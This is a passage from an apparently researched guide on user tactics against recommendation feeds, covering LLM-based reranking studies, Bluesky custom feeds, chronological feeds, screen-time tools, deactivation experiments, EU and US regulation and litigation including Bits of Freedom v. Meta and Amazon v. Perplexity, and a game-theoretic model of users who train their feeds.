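4. It repeats the last two steps until it has opened eight pages, by which time the pool may contain up to 90 films.
5. The model chooses the final ten.

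The user doesn't need a database of release dates, because the model usually knows roughly how old a film is. (Sato removed the years from the titles to make sure that it couldn't simply read them.)

The table compares the results with the site's own list for 100 users in each dataset. A tool that only reordered the site's ten items scored the same as the site, because its list contained the same items.

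| Goal for the ten recommendations | Site's own list | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five later ones | Met for 0% of users | Met for 68% |
| As many film genres as possible | 5.5 genres | 8.9 genres |
| As many music genres as possible | 2.5 genres | 4.3 genres |
| Five household products under $19.99 and five at or above it | Met for 16% of users | Met for 64% |

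Opening even one extra page improved the results considerably. For household products, opening more pages didn't help much, because it is hard to guess a price from a product's name.

Unlike CTRL-Rec, AgentRecommender can handle requests about the list as a whole. In principle, a user could ask for no more than two crash videos in an evening's recommendations. But Sato tested it on simulated sites built from old ratings, and the scores measure the mix of items, not whether anyone would have enjoyed them. As with CTRL-Rec, films are an easier case than a social feed.

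On a real site, the platform could count the eight background visits as signs of interest, much as ad systems do with HARPO's decoys. The visits also slow the page down and add to the load on the site. Sato suggests storing the recommendations the user sees during ordinary browsing and searching those instead.

### When a personal ranker copies old habits

A user could skip these questions and tell a language model to use their watch history to put the best recommendations first. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model given this instruction ranks political videos.

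The researchers used the real YouTube histories of American adults from 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed these histories and recorded the 30 videos that YouTube recommended beside each watched video. The researchers turned these records into 9,848 test cases from 97 people. Each case consisted of ten watched videos, at least half of them about politics or society, and the 30 recommendations that followed. Three language models, two from OpenAI and the open-weight Qwen3.8, then reranked the recommendations using summaries of the videos' transcripts.

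When told only to personalize, the models moved up videos that were closer to the topics the person had been watching and to what the person watched next, as a user might hope. But they also moved up videos that matched the political leaning of the person's history, which made the top of the list ideologically narrower than the top of YouTube's own. For people who had watched conspiratorial or extreme videos, two of the three models moved more such videos towards the top. The third model declines most requests that are openly partisan, and the researchers suspect that its built-in safeguards explain the difference.

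This is the potato chip problem again: the user's own model also treats past viewing as a statement of what they want.

To fix this, the researchers added two instructions to the prompt. The model had to include a wider range of topics and political views while keeping the list relevant, and it had to identify conspiratorial or extreme videos and move them down. This made such videos substantially less prominent with all three models. The lists matched the person's history less closely than those from the simple prompt, but were still more relevant than YouTube's order.

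Nobody watched the reranked lists, so the study doesn't show whether people would have liked them or chosen different videos. The labels for extreme content were also rough. In a check against human judgments, the labelling method identified 88% of the conspiratorial or extreme videos, but 38% of the videos it flagged were neither.

A further test with invented histories suggests that users can't easily predict when the models will give more weight to a video's partisan leaning than to its topic. Topic counted for more in videos about abortion and immigration, but partisan leaning counted for more in videos about elections.

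The extra instructions worked because the researchers had decided what a good list should contain. Individual users would have to decide that themselves, and someone who enjoys conspiracy videos may not ask for fewer. Milli and colleagues found on Twitter that ranking by what users say they want can also narrow a feed. To avoid this, a user has to explicitly ask for opposing views and tolerate seeing them.

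### Custom feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users replace its ranking without having to work around the platform. Since 2023, anyone has been able to build a feed with their own rules and share it. Others can find it in Bluesky's search and pin it next to their usual feeds. The feed's creator can draw on the network's public posts, so they aren't limited to posts that a company's recommender has already selected.

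By 2026, Bluesky had more than 45 million users and over 100,000 custom feeds. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools.

Bluesky's app has no built-in way to create a feed, so most people use an outside tool such as SkyFeed or Graze. The simplest feeds collect posts that contain certain words, hashtags or emoji. These dominate the network, although they miss relevant posts for the same reason keyword filters do. Other feeds draw on lists of trusted accounts, and a few creators write their own recommendation software and run it on their own servers.

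How much upkeep a feed needs depends on its purpose. One interviewee made a feed to catch discussion of a political topic and mostly leaves it alone. Another runs a nature feed and has to deal with spam and self-promotion. A feed for scientists relies on a team of moderators with expertise in different fields. Zhou and colleagues distinguish feeds that provide a service, such as a news digest, from those that hold a community together. Community feeds need more attention because people can join in, quarrel and advertise.

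Someone who wants a feed only for themselves can avoid most of the community work. They still have to notice and change rules that stop working, for example because people have started using a new hashtag. Zhou and colleagues doubt that this suits how people use feeds, since many open them for entertainment and may not have a clear idea of what they want.

Feed creators also know little about how people use their feeds. Bluesky keeps detailed usage records, but creators can't get data at the same level of detail, and they receive few comments from readers. They may not find out that people have stopped reading halfway down. This makes it hard for a custom feed to compete with a platform's recommender on personal relevance, although people who want to avoid rankings based on every pause and skip may consider the lack of data an advantage.

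Almost none of the people who create custom feeds or build tools for them are paid. They give their own time, and some also pay for servers. They disagree about whether to earn money beyond covering their costs. Custom feeds depend on these volunteers. Outside tools such as SkyFeed hosted 85% of custom feeds in 2024, and one developer whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed maintains one of the most popular tools alone. If such a developer loses interest, thousands of feeds could stop working.

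Most users will pin a feed somebody else made and never build their own. Pinning takes a few seconds and works without an extension, but the user depends on a stranger's judgment about what to include, and the stranger can change the rules at any time. Unlike on X or TikTok, though, a user who dislikes the result can pick another feed and keep the same account.

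## Switching off the ranked feed or using it less

A custom feed replaces one ranking with another. People who want less of any feed can switch off the personalized ranking, remove the feed from the page or make the app harder to open. The system doesn't have to learn anything new about the user for these methods to work, but most rely on the user sticking to a decision.

| Method | What changes | Main drawback | Self-control it takes |
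|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Newest posts come first | Frequent posters crowd out the rest | Little, if the setting stays on |
| YouTube history off | The homepage has no recommended videos | Useful suggestions disappear too | Some, because videos still have others beside them |
| Feed-removing extension | The page has no feed, but messages still work | It usually can't change the phone app | Some, because one click switches it off |
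| Delay before opening | The phone imposes a pause and offers a way out | The user can wait it out | A small decision every time |
| Daily time limit | The app closes after a set time | Many limits are easy to extend | Most when the limit arrives |
| Quitting for a period | The account is inactive | The user misses news, events and contacts | Most in the first days |

### Chronological feeds

A non-profiled feed orders posts without using the user's profile. The usual version shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. A crash video appears only if one of those accounts has posted it, and watching it to the end doesn't make the feed show another.

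The largest experiment on chronological feeds took place around the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta employees, published it in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months, they gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranked one.

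| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23,391 | 21,373 |
| Daily time with the ranked feed, compared with the average American user | 73% more | 107% more |
| Daily time with the chronological feed, compared with the same average | 37% more | 84% more |
| Reduction in time from switching | About 21% | About 11% |

The volunteers were heavy users, so even those with a chronological feed spent more time on the app than the average user. Instagram users who got the chronological feed shifted some of the time they saved to TikTok and YouTube.

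The chronological feeds contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw fewer uncivil posts. Switching feeds did not significantly affect polarization or political knowledge. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual ranking around the election, so the comparison group's feed was not typical either.

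An experiment on X suggests one reason attitudes hardly moved. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). There were 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off.

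Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the ranked feed on increased engagement and moved users' political opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect on engagement or opinions. Neither change affected how people felt about the opposing party.

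The accounts people follow may explain the difference. Nature Asia reports that the ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. Users followed some of these activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Someone who switches off the ranking therefore also has reason to review the accounts they follow, since the recommender may have suggested some of them.

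The Meta experiment could only test the effect of switching the ranking off, so it can't show whether earlier use of the ranked feed had already shaped people's views. The X comparison is also limited because participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, and those who had picked the chronological one may be easier to influence with a ranked feed.

A chronological feed may not always reduce engagement. In the simulations in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), it lowered engagement on average but raised it in about a third of the months. It also spread engagement more evenly among the accounts people already followed.

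#### What a chronological feed misses

Putting the newest posts first favours accounts that post a lot. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, of which five post 20 times a day and the other 95 post once every other day. The five supply 100 of roughly 148 daily posts, or 68% of the feed. Muting the busiest accounts helps more than skipping their posts, because skips don't change what a chronological feed shows.

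The average loss of relevance may be small, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter, but it is probably larger for people who rarely open the app. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) quotes users of Mastodon, a social network with chronological feeds. They generally liked chronological order, but one missed seeing the most relevant posts first, and another thought ranking would help "if I've been away for a long time".

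### Removing the feed

Clearing and switching off YouTube's watch history removes recommended videos from the homepage, but nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether people then watch less. Recommendations still appear beside each video, so someone who searches for a video on knife sharpening can still spend an hour watching unrelated ones.

Browser extensions such as News Feed Eradicator remove the feed from the page but leave the rest of the site working, so a user can answer a message on Facebook without seeing the feed.

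In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues assigned 58 university students to one of three versions of Facebook. One had no news feed, one reminded students of what they had come to do, and the third, for comparison, changed only the background, to white. The researchers logged six weeks of use and altered the site during the middle weeks.

Removing the feed and showing reminders both helped students stay on task, but many found the reminders annoying, and some students without a feed worried about missing information. The study had about 19 people per group, too few to estimate how much time an ordinary user would save.

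### A pause before the app opens

People often open apps out of habit. The phone app one sec interrupts this. When a user taps Instagram, one sec shows a breathing exercise for a few seconds, then asks whether to continue or close the app.

*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. The users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app after one sec made them pause. They also made 37% fewer attempts in the sixth week than in the first. Together, the two effects reduced openings by 57%.

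That is a large effect for a pause of a few seconds, but the study had no comparison group without the pause. Its participants had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, and some would probably have cut down without it. Riedel also develops one sec. The researchers measured how often people opened apps instead of how long they used them, so someone who opens TikTok half as often but stays twice as long would count as a success.

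In a separate online experiment with 500 people, the researchers tested each part of the design on its own. The option to close the app was the most effective, and the delay also helped, but a message asking people to reflect did not. An obvious option to close the app is therefore worth including in a similar tool built with a phone's automation settings, while an inspirational quotation probably won't do much.

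### Time limits

A limit works better when people set it before they are tempted. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave about 2,000 American Android users an app to track their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits for individual apps, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day. Nobody had to set a limit, but having the option reduced use of the main social apps and browsers by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%, over 12 weeks.

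The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group to use these apps less for three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, and it was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended. This suggests that scrolling is partly a habit that weakens when people do less of it. Using a model of habit and temptation, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

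Time limits that are easy to override can have little effect on use. TikTok gives teenagers a 60-minute daily limit by default, but they can continue by entering a passcode. In TikTok's test, the limit reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024.

Limits on social media can also shift screen time to other apps. In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers (2022) limited a random half of a group of students to ten minutes of social media a day. The students switched to instant messaging and spent as much time on their devices as before. Their well-being and academic results did not change significantly. The switch may still be an improvement for someone who would rather talk to friends than watch strangers.

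Evidence on whether using social media less improves mood is mixed. In *No More FOMO* (2018), Hunt and colleagues asked some of 143 students to limit their use of three platforms to ten minutes a day each. After three weeks, they were less lonely and less depressed than the students who had used the platforms as usual. But they knew their use was being restricted, and people who expect a break to help may report feeling better.

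### Quitting for a few weeks

Deactivation experiments give the clearest evidence of what happens when people stop using a platform, because researchers can check whether the account is active. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran one before the 2018 American midterm elections and reported it in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). A larger team that included Allcott and Gentzkow ran two more with Meta in 2020.

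| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,661 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time without the platform | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Comparison group | Kept using it | Quit for 1 week | Quit for 1 week |
| Improvement in reported well-being or mood, in standard deviations | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Political polarization | Lower on issues | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

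The 2018 experiment freed an average of an hour a day for participants, who also used other social media less. They watched more television alone and spent more time with friends and family. They also knew less about the news. After the experiment, they reported using the Facebook app about 22% less than the comparison group, so a temporary break may have a lasting effect.

Quitting Facebook changes people's mood much less than their use of time. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. Some people may benefit more than the average, but someone who quits to feel better will probably gain less than someone who quits to free up time.

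All three experiments paid people to leave, and the 2018 one excluded anyone who wanted $102 or more to stay off Facebook for four weeks. The people most attached to Facebook might have gained more from a break, or missed it more. Someone who quits without being paid also has nobody checking whether they reactivate their account.

### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer an alternative to the personalized feed. Each recommender system must have at least one option that does not rely on profiling. This option doesn't have to be the default or chronological, so a list of the most popular posts would qualify.

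Two other articles affect how useful that right is. As Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design*, Article 25 prohibits "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users or make choices harder, and Article 27 requires platforms to let users control their recommendations. Under Article 27(3), platforms must make these controls directly and easily accessible from the part of the app where the ranking appears.

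Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed but switched back to the profiled one whenever users reopened the app or moved between sections. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to select the chronological feed about 300 times a month.

#### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this in 2025, shortly before a national election. On October 2, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken the DSA by failing to preserve users' choice, as Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*. The court reasoned that users don't choose to turn profiling back on by moving to another part of the app. According to Fabbri, it also found that making people choose "again and again" causes choice fatigue and infringes their autonomy.

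Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election, which was less than four weeks away, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to change anything.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2, 2025 | The court gives Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €5 million |
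| October 28, 2025 | The Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspends the order until the end of the year |
| January 6, 2026 | Meta introduces the changes for most Dutch users |
| March 10, 2026 | The Court of Appeal upholds the order and raises the maximum penalty to €10 million |
| May 2026 | Bits of Freedom announces that Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court |
| August 26, 2026 | Bits of Freedom reports that Meta now appears to comply in full |

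The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) sets out the order's two parts. Meta must keep a user's choice of a non-profiled feed when they change sections or close and reopen the app. It must also make the choice easy to reach on the Facebook homepage, on Instagram's Android homepage and in Reels on both platforms.

Bits of Freedom didn't win every point. It argued that the small downward arrow beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure, but the appeal judges considered the arrow a familiar sign for a menu. The judges did not rule on its complaint that the non-profiled version lacked essential functions, because Bits of Freedom had not tied this to a specific claim. A platform might therefore be able to respect a user's choice of feed while making that feed less pleasant to use.

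The appeal ruling is also a weaker precedent than the result suggests. Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the DSA, so the judges dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. Meta still disagrees with the finding and plans to contest it in full proceedings. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the DSA, as the Dutch government noted in an answer to the lower house of parliament. For now, the order protects only users in the Netherlands.

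Even checking whether Meta complied was difficult. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Bits of Freedom describes months of tests. At least 4% of users still had the old design two months after many others had the new one. Meta also regularly showed different groups different versions of the same screen, so the testers often couldn't tell an experiment from a bug or a failure to comply.

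A setting that stays on removes much of the effort, but people still have to switch it on once, and Fabbri asks whether they will. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on how often users change such settings, which suggests it doesn't know either.

### Action against addictive design

Because a chronological feed can still scroll forever, European regulators have also challenged features that remove natural stopping points, mainly infinite scroll and autoplay, which starts the next video by itself.

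In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act. The Commission argued that constantly rewarding users with new content can put them into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". It could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

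The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported for The Next Web that the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk fines of up to $12 billion. In November, the Commission turned to TikTok's recommendations, telling the company to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" that risks exposing children and vulnerable people to harmful content, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok rejected those findings too.

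In the United States, courts have moved faster, mostly on behalf of children. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and awarded the plaintiffs $6 million. Both companies have appealed, according to Scientific American (2026). In August, a judge refused to block SB 976, California's law on addictive feeds for minors. The judge called a personalized feed a "mirror" of the user's own interests rather than protected speech, according to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026).

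The most detailed restrictions come from Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general, announced on August 26, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day
- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
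- no visible counts of likes
- the option of a non-personalized feed

The court has since entered the judgment, and the deadlines are running, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

The settlement is also meant to keep teenagers from moving to another app. The daily limit drops to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms. According to Meta (2026), about 30% of its payment to the states depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting a one-hour limit, a night mode and age checks, and on both making payments of their own.

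Only a parent can lift the new time limit and night block, unlike TikTok's passcode. The settlement doesn't give adults this protection, but they can copy the idea by asking someone they trust to set their screen-time passcode and keep it secret.

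## How platforms respond

Companies have used detection software, store rules, account bans and lawsuits against methods such as false clicks, ad blocking and programs that press buttons for the user. A platform has nothing to counter when a friend keeps someone's screen-time passcode, although it loses some viewing time.

### Detecting false clicks and automated accounts

For an ad company trying to spot decoys, the simplest clue is how often someone clicks. Suppose an ordinary user sees 200 ads a day and clicks 1% of them. AdNauseam, the extension that clicks ads in the background, lets its users choose what share it clicks:

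| AdNauseam setting | Clicks on an average day, including real ones | How often an ordinary user would click at least that much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | One day in seven |
| 5% | 12 | One day in a million |
| 100% | 200 | Never |

A filter that ignores days with 12 or more clicks would lose almost no genuine customers. To catch the 1% setting in a single day, the filter would also have to discard one ordinary day in seven. A month of data makes the 1% setting easier to spot, because it produces about 120 clicks instead of 60, but some people click twice as many ads as others anyway.

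Howe and Nissenbaum ask whether a company that detects the tool would discard the user's data for good or keep checking whether the user had uninstalled it. The company can't use the profiles it ignores to sell ads, so it may not filter out every user it could. Google's filters missed some of AdNauseam's clicks in the 2021 test.

Social platforms look for automated behaviour too. TikTok hampered the AutoLike experiments and banned accounts in the audit by Mosnar and colleagues. These checks protect people from spam and fake popularity, but they can also catch software that presses like on cooking videos for a user who wants more of them. Training a feed by hand looks like ordinary use, but automating it puts the user's account at risk.

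### The contest with ad blockers

In 2023, YouTube began using its video player to warn viewers around the world that ad blockers violate its terms of service. Some viewers could watch only three more videos unless they allowed ads or paid for YouTube Premium. Blocker developers updated their filters to get around the warnings, then updated them again after YouTube changed its code.

An ad blocker stops requests to addresses that supply ads, and a page can detect this by checking whether its ads loaded. In 2024, the developer of SponsorBlock, an extension that skips sponsored segments, reported that YouTube was testing a way to join ads to the video before sending it. The browser then receives a single stream, with no separate ad request to block.

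Google owns YouTube and Chrome, so it sets the rules for many of the blockers. Under Chrome's older extension rules, a blocker's own code could inspect every request and decide whether to let it through. Manifest V3, the current rules, no longer lets ordinary extensions do this. A blocker now has to give Chrome a limited number of filters in advance, in a fixed format, and Chrome applies them.

Google argues that this is safer and faster, because an extension that can read every request can also spy on its user. But it rules out filters that don't fit the format. During 2024 and 2025, Chrome switched off the original uBlock Origin, whose developer now offers Chrome users a simpler version, uBlock Origin Lite. Firefox kept supporting the full version. Extensions that rearrange a page after it loads, such as the reranking tools for X, don't need the capability Google removed.

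### Google's removal of AdNauseam

A company that runs an extension store can remove a tool from it without finding a technical way to defeat the tool. In January 2017, AdNauseam's developers learned that Google had banned it from the Chrome Web Store. They had distributed more than 50,000 copies in about six months, most through that store. According to Howe and Nissenbaum, Google gave no warning and also blocked manual installation and updates, which locked users out of the collections of ads they had saved.

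When the developers asked why, Google cited a rule that an extension must have "a single purpose that is clear to users". They replied that AdNauseam's single purpose was to resist tracking by ad networks. In a later email, Google objected that one extension should not both block and hide content. The developers found this hard to accept, because uBlock, Adblock Plus and other blockers did both and remained in the store.

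AdNauseam's developers offered their own theory in *AdNauseam, Google, and the Myth of the “Acceptable Ad”*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The new version of AdNauseam left ads alone on sites that had promised not to track visitors. If enough sites made that promise, advertisers might move their money to those sites and away from Google's tracking. The developers admit this is speculation.

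A simpler explanation for the removal is that AdNauseam generated false clicks on ads that Google sells. Oddly, Google did not give this reason, though it would have been better than the one it gave. Google told Consumerist, a consumer news site, that it was helping the developers resubmit the extension. On February 17, the developers wrote that they had not heard from Google for a month. In 2025, AdNauseam was still missing from Chrome's store but available for Firefox.

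### Unfollow Everything and the NYU Ad Observatory

Louis Barclay, a British developer, made a browser extension called Unfollow Everything, which automated a feature Facebook already offered. Users can unfollow friends, groups and pages while staying connected to them, but only one at a time. Barclay's extension unfollowed them all, which emptied the news feed. Users could then follow a few again or visit friends' profiles directly. Barclay recalled that his time on Facebook "decreased dramatically", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

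In July 2021, Facebook sent Barclay a letter threatening legal action unless he took the tool down. It also banned him for life, Fortune (2024) reported, and he removed the extension. Researchers at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland had recently asked to use it to study how the news feed affects happiness, according to Gizmodo. Barclay implied that their request led to the letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. In *Facebook Banned Me for Life Because I Help People Use It Less*, he argued that platforms should not be able to threaten people who make tools like his.

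A month after the letter, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the NYU Ad Observatory, according to Engadget's *A researcher is suing Meta*. The project used a browser extension to collect the political ads that volunteers saw on Facebook. Facebook said it had to protect people's privacy and pointed to an order from the US Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Engadget reports that such tactics have led some researchers to rely on data that volunteers donate.

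#### Zuckerman v. Meta

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version of Barclay's tool without facing the same threat, so in May 2024 he sued Meta first, represented by lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute. He also planned to study whether people without a news feed spend less time on Facebook and find it less addictive.

Zuckerman's case relied on a little-known part of Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what users post. That part protects companies and individuals that supply tools for filtering content a user considers objectionable. In his *Complaint* (2024), he argued that an extension that empties a feed is such a tool. If the court disagreed, he wanted it to rule that the extension broke neither Meta's terms nor the laws against computer hacking.

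Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case at Meta's request without deciding either question. She ruled that it was too early to decide because Zuckerman had not built the tool, though he had told the court that the tool and the study were "nearly ready to launch". In the Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet*, his lawyer expressed disappointment that Zuckerman would have to write the code first.

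The written order of November 22, 2024 allows Zuckerman to sue again, but the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* now lists the case as concluded. Developers may therefore still have to build a tool, and perhaps risk a lawsuit, before a court rules on whether it is legal.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A more recent case concerns software that acts for a user instead of only hiding things from them. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon. When a user asks it to find a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser carries out the steps and exchanges all the data with Amazon.

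Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow the assistant on its site. Perplexity refused to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026) by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of breaking a 2024 agreement to pause AI shopping and of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

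| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon sues Perplexity under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking |
| March 2026 | A district court orders Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts |
| March 17, 2026 | The appeals court pauses the order before it takes effect |
| August 4, 2026 | The appeals court cancels the order and returns the case to the district court |
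| September 10, 2026 | The appeals court rejects Amazon's request to reconsider |

The main law in the case, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The appeals court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, while the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so it was the person using Comet who accessed the site. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the clearest account of this design came from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined in support of Perplexity.

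The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of people who use an AI browser. They distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the same court had held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. In that case, the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers and focused on whether it had permission.

The result is encouraging for people who rerank their feeds, because an extension such as Alexandria, which reads posts in the user's browser and sends them to a server for scoring, is similar in design to Comet. A service that logs in to X from its own servers might fare worse, because the ruling depended on where the requests came from. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime" for AI agents, and they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws.

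Users may also have less protection than the companies that make their tools. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling, but law professor Eric Goldman, in comments there, asks what it means for users if they are the ones accessing the site. Amazon could sue them, though closing their accounts would be much easier.

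An earlier dispute shows how much a contract can matter. hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, won an appeals court ruling in 2022 that copying them probably wasn't hacking. The district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a permanent ban and $500,000 in damages.

In August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so Comet can shop while the lawsuit continues.

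### User and platform as players in a game

Bans and lawsuits can stop a tool, but they can't stop people from changing how they click. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model what happens when a platform learns from people who know it is learning. The user and the platform play a repeated game. Before it begins, the platform commits to a rule for recommending items and to a set of user types it can recognize, such as "horror fan". The user knows both. Each round then has four steps:

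1. The platform recommends an item based on its current belief about the user's type.
2. The user responds, for example by clicking or ignoring it.
3. Both receive a payoff.
4. The platform updates its belief about each type:

New belief = old belief × chance that this type would respond this way, rescaled so that all the beliefs add up to 1

A naive user does whatever pays best in the current round. A strategic user works out what the platform will eventually believe and chooses the behaviour with the highest long-run payoff:

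Long-run payoff = average payoff per recommendation − λ × departure from natural behaviour

Here λ is the effort of behaving unnaturally. Someone who finds it hard to skip a video they like has a high λ and will train their feed less.

#### When training the feed helps both sides

The main example in the research uses invented numbers. A platform offers ten horror films and ten comedies, and it earns a point for every click. It recognizes people who click only horror, only comedies, or both. One user likes eight of the horror films and six of the comedies.

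If the user clicks everything they like, the platform infers that they enjoy horror and comedy equally and splits the feed evenly. They then like 70 of every 100 recommendations. If they ignore all comedies, even the ones they like, the platform infers that they are a horror fan and shows them almost nothing else. They then like about 80 of every 100, and the platform gets more clicks too.

Cen and colleagues prove that when the user and the platform have identical payoffs and the rule stays fixed, the platform always does at least as well with a strategic user as with a naive one. The same is true in this example, where the platform counts every click as a success but the user benefits only from clicking films they like.

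#### When it corrupts the data

Problems start when the platform wants to use the data for another purpose. Suppose it considers removing toxic films, which include four horror films the user likes and the four comedies they dislike. Six horror films and six comedies would remain. The table shows how many of every 100 recommendations the user would like and click in the long run.

| What the user clicks | Current rule | New rule |
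|---|---|---|
| Everything they like | 70 | 83 |
| Only horror they like | 80 | 67 |
| Only comedies they like | 60 | 100 |

The platform has seen this user click only horror, so it predicts that the new rule would reduce clicks from 80 to 67 and drops the plan. Under the new rule, the user would actually switch to clicking only comedies and would like every recommendation. Both sides lose because the recorded clicks showed how the user had adapted to the old rule rather than what they liked. If the clicks had reflected the user's tastes, the platform would have predicted a rise from 70 to 83.

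(The model compares long-run results. A real platform would take time to unlearn the user's history of horror films.)

Cen and colleagues prove that the problem can remain when a platform uses more than three types. Even if the types describe a user's behaviour in great detail, the platform's prediction can be badly wrong for a slightly different rule and some set of tastes. But if users are naive, more detailed types let the platform predict the effect of a new rule as accurately as it likes.

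Adding types can also backfire when users are strategic. If the platform adds a type that matches the user's pretence more closely but comes with a worse feed, the user has to exaggerate more to get the old feed back, and the platform may end up with fewer clicks. Switching to a new signal can have a similar result. If people hold back likes, Facebook might instead measure how long they pause on posts, but people might then learn this and control their pauses too.

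Pretending therefore harms a platform only if the user gains enough from it to justify the effort and the platform wants to change its rule or use the data elsewhere. The user might gain enough if no type fits them, their moods change, or one click brings too much of the same thing. Harming a large platform would also take many such users.

The proofs show that serious errors are possible, but they don't show that such errors are common. They also assume that users know the platform's rule. Real users often act on mistaken theories about it, which Cen and colleagues expect to make things worse, though they leave this case to future work. The results about shared benefits also don't apply to someone who sends decoys so that the platform learns as little as possible.

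#### What trust would mean

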